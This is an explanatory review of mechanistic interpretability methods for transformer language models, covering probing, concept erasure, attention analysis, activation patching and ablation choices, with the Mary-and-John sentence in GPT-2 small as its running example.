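# Locating concepts, testing algorithms and tracing information flow inside transformer models

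## How a transformer computes, and the three questions asked of it

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It takes in a stretch of text and scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. The result is a program in the form of very large tables of numbers, whose rules nobody wrote by hand. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what that program does.

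A researcher can read and overwrite every weight and intermediate result in the network. In that sense, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, people already have all the low-level causal facts about a model. But they lack a description that a person can follow and that is still true of the network. Researchers have looked for such descriptions by asking where the network holds a concept, which algorithm it carries out, and what route information takes from the input to the output. A method can answer one of these questions without answering the other two.

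*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". English speakers expect the next word to be "Mary". GPT-2 small, the smallest of a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, also predicts "Mary".

### Tokens, heads and a running sum

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list (about 50,000 in GPT-2). The example sentence about Mary and John becomes fourteen tokens. "Mary" is the second, "John" is the fourth and tenth, and the final "to" is the fourteenth. The model then looks up a vector for each token (a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small) in a table called the embedding matrix. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

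From here on every position has its own running vector, the residual stream. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads followed by one MLP. Each of these components takes the current stream as input, computes a new vector and adds it to the stream:

- after the attention heads: x′ = x + h₁ + h₂ + … + h₁₂
- after the MLP: x″ = x′ + m(x′)

Components change the stream only by adding to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever a component adds stays there unless a later component adds the negative. Researchers say a component "reads" the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix, and "writes" to it when it adds a vector.

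An attention head moves information between positions. At the position it is working on, the head computes a query vector, and at that position and every earlier one it computes a key vector. The dot product of the query with each key (multiply the two lists entry by entry and sum) gives a match score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then takes the stream at each of those positions, passes it through two further matrices, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the output at position i is

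Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_V W_O, with j running from 1 to i.

The weights aᵢⱼ determine where the information comes from, and the matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head copies and in what form. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separable. For example, a head that puts a weight of 0.8 on "Mary" at the final "to" might copy the name itself, or only the fact that some name was in second place.

An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by an input matrix, which gives one number per hidden unit, or neuron, and passes each number through a fixed non-linear function to get that neuron's activation. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, which the MLP scales by the activation and adds to the stream. So one can think of a neuron as detecting a pattern and adding its output vector in response, although a person may not recognise the pattern.

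These rules constrain how the model can process the Mary and John sentence. Attention heads can't use later tokens, so at the second and fourth tokens the network has no information that John will occur again. The network can first detect the repetition at the tenth token, and only an attention head can move that information to the fourteenth, where the model must produce its answer.

### From the last vector to a score

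After the twelfth layer, the model normalises the stream at the last position (which keeps its size in a standard range) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the normalised stream with a token's vector is that token's logit, or raw score. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so a single logit means little. Researchers therefore usually work with a logit difference, here logit(Mary) − logit(John). Over 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Its average probability was only 49%, though, because other words can also follow "to",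 and the logit difference ignores them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small on the same kind of sentence, presumably because the right name must score higher than every other token, not just the wrong name.

Since every component only adds to the stream, the final vector is a sum. For GPT-2 small, leaving aside some constant terms, it is

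x = e + a₁ + … + a₁₄₄ + m₁ + … + m₁₂

where e is the embedding at the last position, the a's are the outputs of the 144 heads there and the m's those of the twelve MLPs. The unembedding is linear, so it can act on each term separately. The normalisation is the one obstacle, because it divides by a number ρ, a measure of the size of the whole vector x. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the exact result. Let w be the unembedding vector for Mary minus the one for John, after rescaling by the normalisation's learned weights. Then

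logit(Mary) − logit(John) = (w·e + Σ w·aᵢ + Σ w·mₗ) / ρ.

Once ρ has the value that it took in the actual run, each component has a share of its own, and the shares add up to the logit difference. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. (GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the mean of the vector, but that step is linear and can go into w.) Here is the calculation with invented numbers and ρ = 10:

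| Component, at the final "to" | Dot product with w | Share of the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Head A, which copies "Mary" | +32 | +3.2 |
| Head B, which writes against "Mary" | −9 | −0.9 |
| A late MLP | +5 | +0.5 |
| Embedding and everything else | +2 | +0.2 |
| Total | +30 | +3.0 |

Real models also have components like Head B. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that reliably push against the right answer. But four rows are far too few for a real model. When *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* applied the formula to a Qwen model on a different task, 14 heads accounted for half of the direct effect and 46 for 80%.

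The table divides the difference exactly among the components, but it predicts the effect of removing one much less reliably. Suppose a researcher deletes Head A's output. Subtracting its share predicts a difference of −0.2, a slight preference for John. But the deletion also makes the final vector smaller, so ρ changes too. If ρ falls to 8, the remaining dot products give −2/8, or −0.25. That error is harmless, and papers such as *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) openly treat the divisor as fixed. The larger problem is that later components take Head A's output as part of their input. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that a later head may amplify or cancel what an earlier one wrote, and that some outputs favour the answer only after an MLP has transformed them. A head that marks John as repeated at the tenth token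 has a direct share of exactly zero because it adds nothing at the last position, but the answer may still depend on it.

### Concepts as directions

The stream at the tenth token has to hold several facts at once in 768 numbers: that the word is John, that it is a name, and perhaps that it has occurred before. The linear representation hypothesis is a proposed explanation of how it does this. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's popularity to a 2022 paper on toy models, which it summarizes as "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the hypothesis as a formula in which each concept Cᵢ has a vector cᵢ and the activation is the sum h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

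Suppose activations have only two dimensions. The horizontal axis encodes which name it is (+1 for Mary, −1 for John), and the vertical axis encodes whether the name has occurred before (1 for yes, 0 for no). Mary is then at (1, 0), the first John at (−1, 0) and the second John at (−1, 1). The dot product of an activation with the vertical axis shows whether the name has occurred before, regardless of which name it is. If a researcher sets the vertical coordinate to zero, the second John becomes identical to the first, so the activation still encodes the name but no longer encodes the repetition. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) draws a similar picture for verbs, with singular or plural on one axis and the identity of the verb on the other. A concept with many values, such as which of a hundred names this is, may need several axes. These axes span a subspace, and the rest of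 the space, at right angles to it, should hold no linear trace of the concept.

There is no reason for such a direction to line up with any one of the 768 coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the outputs unchanged. MLP neurons are different because the non-linear function acts on each one separately, so a rotation would change the result. This gives some reason to hope that single neurons mean something, a reason that doesn't apply to single coordinates of the stream.

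The strong form of the hypothesis is that all concepts have linear directions. This looks false, since some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance. The weak form is that some concepts do. Lee and colleagues object that the weak form can hardly fail, because a defender can answer any counterexample by saying it was not one of the "some". They want each claim to specify the model, the location, the concept and the data. In one of their examples, the result for a network that had learned the board game Othello depended on how the concept was stated. Linear classifiers did poorly at telling black discs from white (62 to 75% correct) but reached 99% at telling the current player's discs from the opponent's.

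They also distinguish between the claim that a concept is linearly readable from an activation and the claim that the model uses that concept to produce the output. Papers tend to conflate the two. A classifier can support the first claim, but the second is about causes.

### Causal models

A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes its value from the others. An arrow runs from Y to X if changing Y alone can change X. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and discards its rule. The variables downstream are then recomputed with the new value, and those upstream stay the same. This summarizes the definitions of Geiger and colleagues.

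A transformer is a causal model, with activations as variables and layers as rules. We can also write a much smaller causal model for the Mary and John sentence. Let N₁, N₂ and N₃ be the three names in order, let R be the name that occurs twice, and let the answer be whichever of N₁ and N₂ is not R. In the original sentence, R is John and the answer is Mary. If we intervene to set R to Mary, the answer becomes John, even though the sentence has not changed. If the network works in the same way, some part of its activations plays the role of R, and replacing that part should also change the answer to John. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, frames its tests this way, with the language model as the low-level causal model and the researcher's hypothesis as the high-level one.

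### Three questions about one sentence

*Where is the concept?* To answer this, the researcher starts from a concept and looks for the part of the network that represents it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) contrasts this with reverse engineering, which starts from the network's parts and tries to work out what each one does. Suppose a classifier reads "John is the repeated name" off a direction in the stream at the final "to". The network might use that direction to rule John out, or the direction might have no effect on later components. The classifier may also have found a different concept, because in sentences of this form the repeated name is always the subject of the last clause.

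*Which algorithm does the network carry out?* "Drop the repeated name" and "drop the subject of the last clause" both give Mary here, so a correct answer doesn't show which rule the model uses. Wang and colleagues tested passages where the rules give different results, by putting a short extra sentence about Mary ("Mary had a good day") between the trip to the store and John's gift. Both names now occur twice, so the repetition rule has no name left to output, while the subject rule still gives Mary. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23% of these passages, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence and 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. Repetition therefore matters, and the subject rule can't be the whole explanation. But the repetition rule alone doesn't explain why the model still chose correctly about three times in four. The experiment also used only inputs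 and outputs, so even a perfect fit to one rule would not have shown where in the network to find R.

*By what route does the information travel?* Even the repetition rule can be implemented by more than one route. A head at the tenth token could find the earlier John and mark the name as repeated, a second head could carry the mark to the final "to", and a third could use it to pick out Mary and copy her name. The circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small is roughly of this kind. Alternatively, heads at the last position could fetch all three names directly, and an MLP there could cancel the one that arrived twice. The high-level model with R describes both networks equally well. Knowing the route also doesn't tell us what travels along it. The mark could carry the name "John" or only a pointer to the fourth token, and a diagram of the connections would look the same.

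A recent result suggests that, in practice, answering one of these questions can leave another unanswered. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used two automated methods to find the heads and MLPs that matter most for each of six tasks, including the Mary and John type, in five models. Deleting the components found for a task hurt performance on that task. With one method, though, it lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than deleting the components found for a different task. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. Most of the important components were the same whether the model was doing addition or choosing between two names, so a list of them could not show which algorithm the model was using for either task.

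## 2016 to 2020: trained classifiers and attention maps

In the late 2010s, most interpretability researchers observed networks without changing them. They trained classifiers on the activations to find concepts, and drew the attention weights as heat maps to follow information from one word to another. Both methods take little compute and are still in use, but neither shows by itself what causes the output.

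### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, worked on image classifiers. They froze a trained network, collected the activation hₖ at layer k for many images, and fitted a small classifier to predict the image's category:

fₖ(hₖ) = softmax(W hₖ + b)

W has one row per category. A category's score is the dot product of its row with the activation, plus its entry in b. Training changes only W and b to lower the cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability given to the right category). This problem is convex, so training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Each layer gets its own probe.

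In ResNet-50, a fifty-layer image classifier, the probe's error rate fell almost steadily, from 99% on the raw pixels to 77% about halfway up and 31% at the last block. No layer can contain more information about the image than the layer it is computed from, but a linear classifier can use more of that information at later layers. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and researchers came to use probe accuracy by layer to map where a network computes a concept.

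One of their results should have made people cautious about such maps, because it showed that a probe can do well on an untrained network. In a small network for recognising digits, the first layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% while the weights were still random.

Probing spread quickly after 2018, when large pretrained transformers began to beat older models. One of these was Google's BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) attributes probing's popularity to the fact that these models performed well but little was understood about how they did it.

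### When the probe does the work

Suppose an activation has one coordinate, a, for the second name in a sentence and another, b, for the third, with +1 for John and −1 for Mary, and no component of the model has compared the two names. The names match at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and differ at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs average to (0, 0), so a linear probe trained to detect a match on equal numbers of all four ends up with zero weights and does no better than chance. But a probe with two hidden neurons can compute max(0, a + b) + max(0, −a − b), which is 2 if the names match and 0 if they don't. It scores 100% by comparing the names itself.

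In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) described the general problem that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from an activation that preserves everything about the input. They proposed a test and ran it on ELMo, a recurrent language model that predates BERT. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as a past-tense verb in every sentence. A probe can only learn such labels by memorising them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

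| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one and much better able to memorise. Dropout, then the usual way to regularise a probe, did little to improve its selectivity. The test also made layers harder to compare, because the linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can identify words more easily from the first layer, and that it uses their identity as a shortcut to predict the part of speech.

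Control tasks have a weakness of their own. As *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out, they assume that the activations contain no information about the random labels. But the word determines its label, and activations usually do identify the word. A good score on the control task may therefore partly reflect the model. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) takes another approach and counts the bits needed to send someone both the probe and the labels, given the activations. A probe that memorises a long list then has a high cost, however accurate it is. (The same worry about complexity later came up for alignment maps.)

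Even a selective probe doesn't show whether the network uses the concept. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe on a recurrent network trained on this data still distinguished past from present 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for one trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% by chance. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In a separate comparison on the full data, replacing those vectors with random ones lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

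### Removing the concept

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed erasing a concept from a model's activations and checking whether the model's predictions get worse. If they don't, the model probably wasn't relying on that concept.

Deleting the direction a probe uses may not erase the concept from the activation. In a two-coordinate example from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), the activation stores a value y, either +1 or −1, twice, as (y, y), and a probe uses only the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. The deletion breaks the model if its later layers use the first coordinate, even though y is still there. If they use the second, the model is unaffected, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that it doesn't need y. Jiang found the same pattern in a small transformer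 that tracks how deeply brackets are nested. Deleting the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, yet a refitted probe still read the depth perfectly.

Elazar and colleagues used a method from *Null It Out* (2020), iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the deletion. It trains a linear classifier and removes its direction w (scaled to length one) from every activation,

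h′ = h − (h·w)w

and then trains a new classifier on what is left, until no classifier beats guessing the most common class. In Jiang's example this takes two rounds.

*LEACE* (2023) gives a more economical solution, based on a theorem: linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every class. One half of the proof is short. A linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class average, and for a convex loss (such as cross-entropy) the average loss is at least the loss at that average output. If all the class averages coincide, the predictor might as well give one fixed answer. So it is enough to make the averages equal. In the example they are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and removing the single diagonal direction sends every activation to (0, 0). For real activations the formula is

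r(x) = x − M⁺PM(x − μ)

where μ is the overall average, M rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in all directions, P projects onto the directions that correlate with the concept, and M⁺ undoes the rescaling. Of all the linear maps (with an offset) that equalise the averages, this one changes the activations least, in mean squared distance.

Elazar and colleagues erased six grammatical properties from BERT's last layer. In their main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy started at about 94%. A probe predicted one of the properties, whether a word begins a phrase, with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. After INLP removed this property, BERT's accuracy went from 94.00% to 94.21%, so BERT was not using the information at that layer even though it was easy to read. Across the six properties,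 probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from erasure (0.085), though six points are very few.

Elazar and colleagues suspect that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers. In a version of the test with the word hidden, which is closer to how BERT was trained, erasing the boundary information did lower accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 57.5%.

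The random directions matter more for the properties that BERT did seem to need, because INLP removes many directions and a model may fail simply because too little of the activation is left. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the six experiments with both erasers. The table gives BERT's accuracy, which was 94.1 per cent before erasure.

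| Property erased | INLP | As many random directions | LEACE | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With INLP, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of the three properties, so we can't draw conclusions about grammar from those results. With LEACE, erasing the property always did more damage than the control, but the effects were much smaller. Erasing the coarse part of speech lowered performance by 4 points, compared with 32 in the original experiment.

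LEACE guarantees only that linear predictors fail. In the example with two names, the average activation is (0, 0) whether or not the names match, so LEACE has nothing to erase, but an MLP in the next layer could still compute whether they match. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), which still uses LEACE as its main eraser, also distinguishes between equal averages over all the data and equal averages within each category of the task. An eraser could remove the average difference between men and women across a set of biographies but leave an average difference between male and female nurses.

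### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights seem to offer an easy way to trace how information moves between positions, since they determine how much each position draws on every other. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the weights explain predictions in recurrent networks with one attention layer, which classify a text from a weighted average of the vectors at its word positions. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

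Attention weights did not consistently match another measure of each word's importance, and changing them did not consistently change the output. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the weights and a measure based on gradients (how much the output responds to a small change in each word) averaged 0.37. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but Jain and Wallace found another set that highlighted "was" and left the output at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. The correlation rose to about 0.65 in a simpler network that encodes each word on its own. Jain and Wallace suspect that each position in the recurrent network already contains information from the whole text, so the weight on a position does not apply only to the word there.

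Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that some of these tasks don't need attention at all. On one news dataset, a model with equal weights on every word scored 0.960 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, and the ordinary model scored 0.964. Shuffling the weights should therefore change little there. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, so no model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained rival models to copy the original's predictions while making the attention weights as different as possible. These models succeeded, although their weights differed less from the original's than those in Jain and Wallace's experiment.

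Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the weights as fixed guides for a simple classifier that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with a rival's, so the original weights do carry information about which words matter. Still, Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that the existence of rivals should worry anyone who wants the one faithful account of how a model reached its answer, rather than a plausible one. Tracing information flow requires a faithful account, so their concession seems more important here than their reply.

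### Attention rollout and attention flow

Transformers make the problem worse because they stack attention layers. By the fifth layer the vector at position 2 is a mixture of many tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to correct for this. They average the attention weights over the heads in each layer to get a matrix A, and mix in the identity matrix I to represent the residual stream:

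R = 0.5A + 0.5I

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices across layers. Take three tokens and two layers, with invented weights. At position 3, the attention weights on the three positions are (0, 0.4, 0.6) in layer 1 and (0, 0.8, 0.2) in layer 2, which gives the bottom rows of R₁ and R₂:

```
       R₂                 R₁                  R₂R₁
1    0    0        1    0    0        1     0     0
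0.3  0.7  0    ×   0.4  0.6  0    =   0.58  0.42  0
0    0.4  0.6      0    0.2  0.8      0.16  0.36  0.48
```

Position 3 never attends to token 1, but rollout assigns token 1 a share of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 through position 2. Token 2 has two paths, and their shares add up to 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36.

Attention flow treats the same numbers as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each token to position 3. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so token 1 gets 0.4, token 2 gets 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and token 3 gets 0.6. Each maximum is computed separately, so they need not sum to one.

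Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and measured the change in the output. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a pretrained model fine-tuned for sentiment, they compared the methods with gradients instead, and the correlations fell to 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14, in the same order. Flow is also slow, because the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left it out of its experiments for that reason.

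Both methods use only the weights aᵢⱼ and ignore the value vectors, which carry the information a head copies. If the matrices W_V W_O in layer 1 turned token 1's vector into zero, none of it would reach position 3, but rollout would still give 0.16. The score would also be the same if an MLP at position 2 cancelled the information, or if token 1 made the answer less likely. The equal split between attention and the residual stream is also an assumption. In models like GPT-2, where each position attends only to itself and earlier ones, the scores also favour early tokens, and Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for this.

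In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) hold the attention weights and neuron activations at their values from the actual run, then work backwards from the answer's logit, dividing it into positive and negative shares among value vectors and neurons. Components in the first layer received large shares on every prompt, even when the prompt no longer contained the task, so a large share is weak evidence that a component matters for the task.

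### Readable does not mean used

Researchers concluded that finding information in an activation doesn't show that the model uses it. Mueller and colleagues think the field moved towards interventions such as activation patching partly because probing lacked consistent baselines and causal checks.

Probes remain common in 2025 and 2026, both as a first step before an intervention and as a baseline for newer methods such as sparse autoencoders. Using Hewitt and Liang's control is still standard advice, for instance in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control to probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B that predict whether patching in an activation from the model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so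 a probe could score well just by detecting the position. To account for this, the control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.

Jiang combined probing with full erasure, using INLP on two pretrained models fine-tuned for tasks such as bracket tracking. Erasing the variable that the probe could read reduced the models' relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%, so the models were using that information. But in every pretrained model that Jiang ran, the probe was most accurate several layers after the point where erasure did the most damage, so choosing the layer with the highest probe accuracy would have missed the layer where erasure mattered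 most.

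## 2020 to 2022: swapping activations to find causes

Erasing a concept from an activation can leave a vector that may not match any real input. From 2020, researchers increasingly replaced activations instead. They ran the model on two inputs that differed in one respect and copied an activation from one run into the other. If the output changes, the copied activation must carry some difference between the inputs that affects the answer.

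### Total and indirect effects

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) took the idea of a mediator from medical statistics. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches, and the aspirin patients take for them may affect the disease too. Aspirin is then a mediator, because part of the drug's effect passes through it. The paper treated the parts of a language model as mediators between the input text and the model's prediction.

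After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. Vig and colleagues measured gender bias by the ratio y = p(he)/p(she), here 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 2.4% and 31.5%, so y was 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the proportional change in y:

TE = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

Now let z be the activation of one component. The natural indirect effect keeps the word "nurse" but gives z the value it has for "man". The natural direct effect does the opposite:

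- NIE = y(nurse, with z from "man") / y(nurse) − 1
- NDE = y(man, with z from "nurse") / y(nurse) − 1

Vig and colleagues averaged each effect over many prompts. They could measure the effects directly because a network can be run again with a change made to it. Medical researchers have to estimate such effects under assumptions, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

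To test attention heads, they used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed "she" to "he", and compared the probabilities of "was caring" and "was screaming". In GPT-2 small, replacing the attention weights of 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as replacing all of them. The first six heads selected were all in layers 4 and 5. Most of the other heads contributed little, and many reduced the effect. In every GPT-2 model except the smallest, more of the effect went through the heads than around them.

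They also replaced single coordinates of each layer's output vector, which they call neurons, on 2,873 prompts about professions. In GPT-2 small, replacing 4% of the coordinates was enough to match the effect of replacing them all, and more than half of these were in the word embeddings or the first layer.

The effects of individual heads added up to roughly their joint effect, with a gap of at most 11.3%. The effects of individual coordinates added up to 4.0, while their joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that the coordinates work synergistically, but part of the gap for coordinates probably comes from the measure. The ratio p(he)/p(she) is the exponential of the logit difference. If two coordinates each add 1 to that difference, each has an effect of e − 1 ≈ 1.7 alone, and together they have an effect of e² − 1 ≈ 6.4, even though their contributions to the logits add.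 The measure distorts the attention results less because those effects were much smaller (0.25 in total), and the exponential is nearly linear for small changes.

### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching applies the same swap to any component and any task. For example, the source input can be the Mary and John sentence. The base input is the same sentence changed to end with "Mary gave a drink to", so the right answer is "John".

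1. Run the model on the source input, save the output of one attention head, and record logit(Mary) − logit(John).
2. Run the model on the base input and record the same logit difference.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite the head's output with the saved one. Let the later layers recompute, and record the difference once more.

The effect of the patch is usually put on a scale from the base result to the source result:

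effect = (LD patched − LD base) / (LD source − LD base)

For example, if the logit difference is −3 for the base, 3 for the source and 1.5 after the patch, the effect is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Repeating the third step for every head shows which heads matter.

Activation patching can reveal only components that respond to what differs between the two inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can reveal components that deal with who the person is, but not components that register that the answer should be a country, because both prompts call for a country.

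The heads a researcher finds depend on which words they change. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues had identified three "name movers", heads that copy the right name to the output at the last position. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found only one of these heads by patching when they changed the third name in the sentence. When they changed the first two names instead, they found all three with almost every version of the method.

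Zhang and Nanda also compared swapping a word with adding random noise to its embedding, a method that other researchers had used to look for stored facts. On normal sentences, the name movers put 58% of their attention on the right name. When the third name was swapped, they attended in the same way, but with the two names' roles reversed. With noise, they put 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the signals that normally steer the name movers recovered the whole logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever a suitable word exists, since noise seems to disrupt the mechanism under study.

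### What to put in a component's place

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what changes, so the researcher has to choose what to put in its place. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, mean ablation with its average over a set of texts, and resample ablation with its output on some other text. Li and Subramani point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. If a head adds nearly the same vector on every text, later layers may rely on that constant, and zero ablation removes it along with the information about the current text. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument that mean ablation also takes the model too far from activations it could actually produce.

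Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compared zero, mean and resample ablation on an attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open model. They measured the divisor ρ in the final normalisation on the tokens where the head contributed most to the right answer. Zero ablation reduced ρ on 100% of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%. A smaller ρ makes the remaining contributions larger. For one head in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been adding to it.

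Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single fact. Suppose a neuron has activation a on the first statement and a′ on the second, with midpoint m. Replacing a with a value v then gives a "dose" of

λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between the statements, and −1 is a full swap. Here are two invented pairs, for a neuron whose average over the whole dataset is 3.4:

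| Activations on the two statements | Dose from zero ablation | Dose from mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | −1.5 | 0.2 |
| 3.2 and 2.8 | −15 | 2 |

The researcher does not choose the size of the change that mean ablation or zero ablation makes. Mean ablation nearly removes the signal in the first pair but doubles it in the second. Zero ablation overshoots a full swap in both pairs, by a factor of fifteen in the second.

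*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a component's activation with the constant that gives the lowest expected loss. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better on average, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses for different constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term. The resulting loss shows how well the model can do without the component's information, although the best constant may be a value the component never takes.

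These choices can change the conclusion drawn from a published result. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeated a test of Wang and colleagues' circuit, ablating every head outside it and measuring how much of the model's performance remained. Resample ablation gave systematically lower scores than mean ablation. Some versions of the test gave scores above 100% or below 0%, which would have made the circuit look much less convincing.

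### Probability or logit difference

Measuring a patch's effect by the change in probability can hide components that work against the right answer, because a probability can't fall below zero. In Zhang and Nanda's experiment, the right name had an average probability of 0.03 in the base run, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which meant a fall of 0.027 or more. For one of the two heads known to push against the right name, the fall was 0.022, so they missed it. They detected both heads when they used the logit difference instead.

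When the base sentence contained three unrelated names, the right name's probability was 0.0005. In that case, measuring the effect of a swap by logit difference still identified both heads, while measuring it by probability identified neither.

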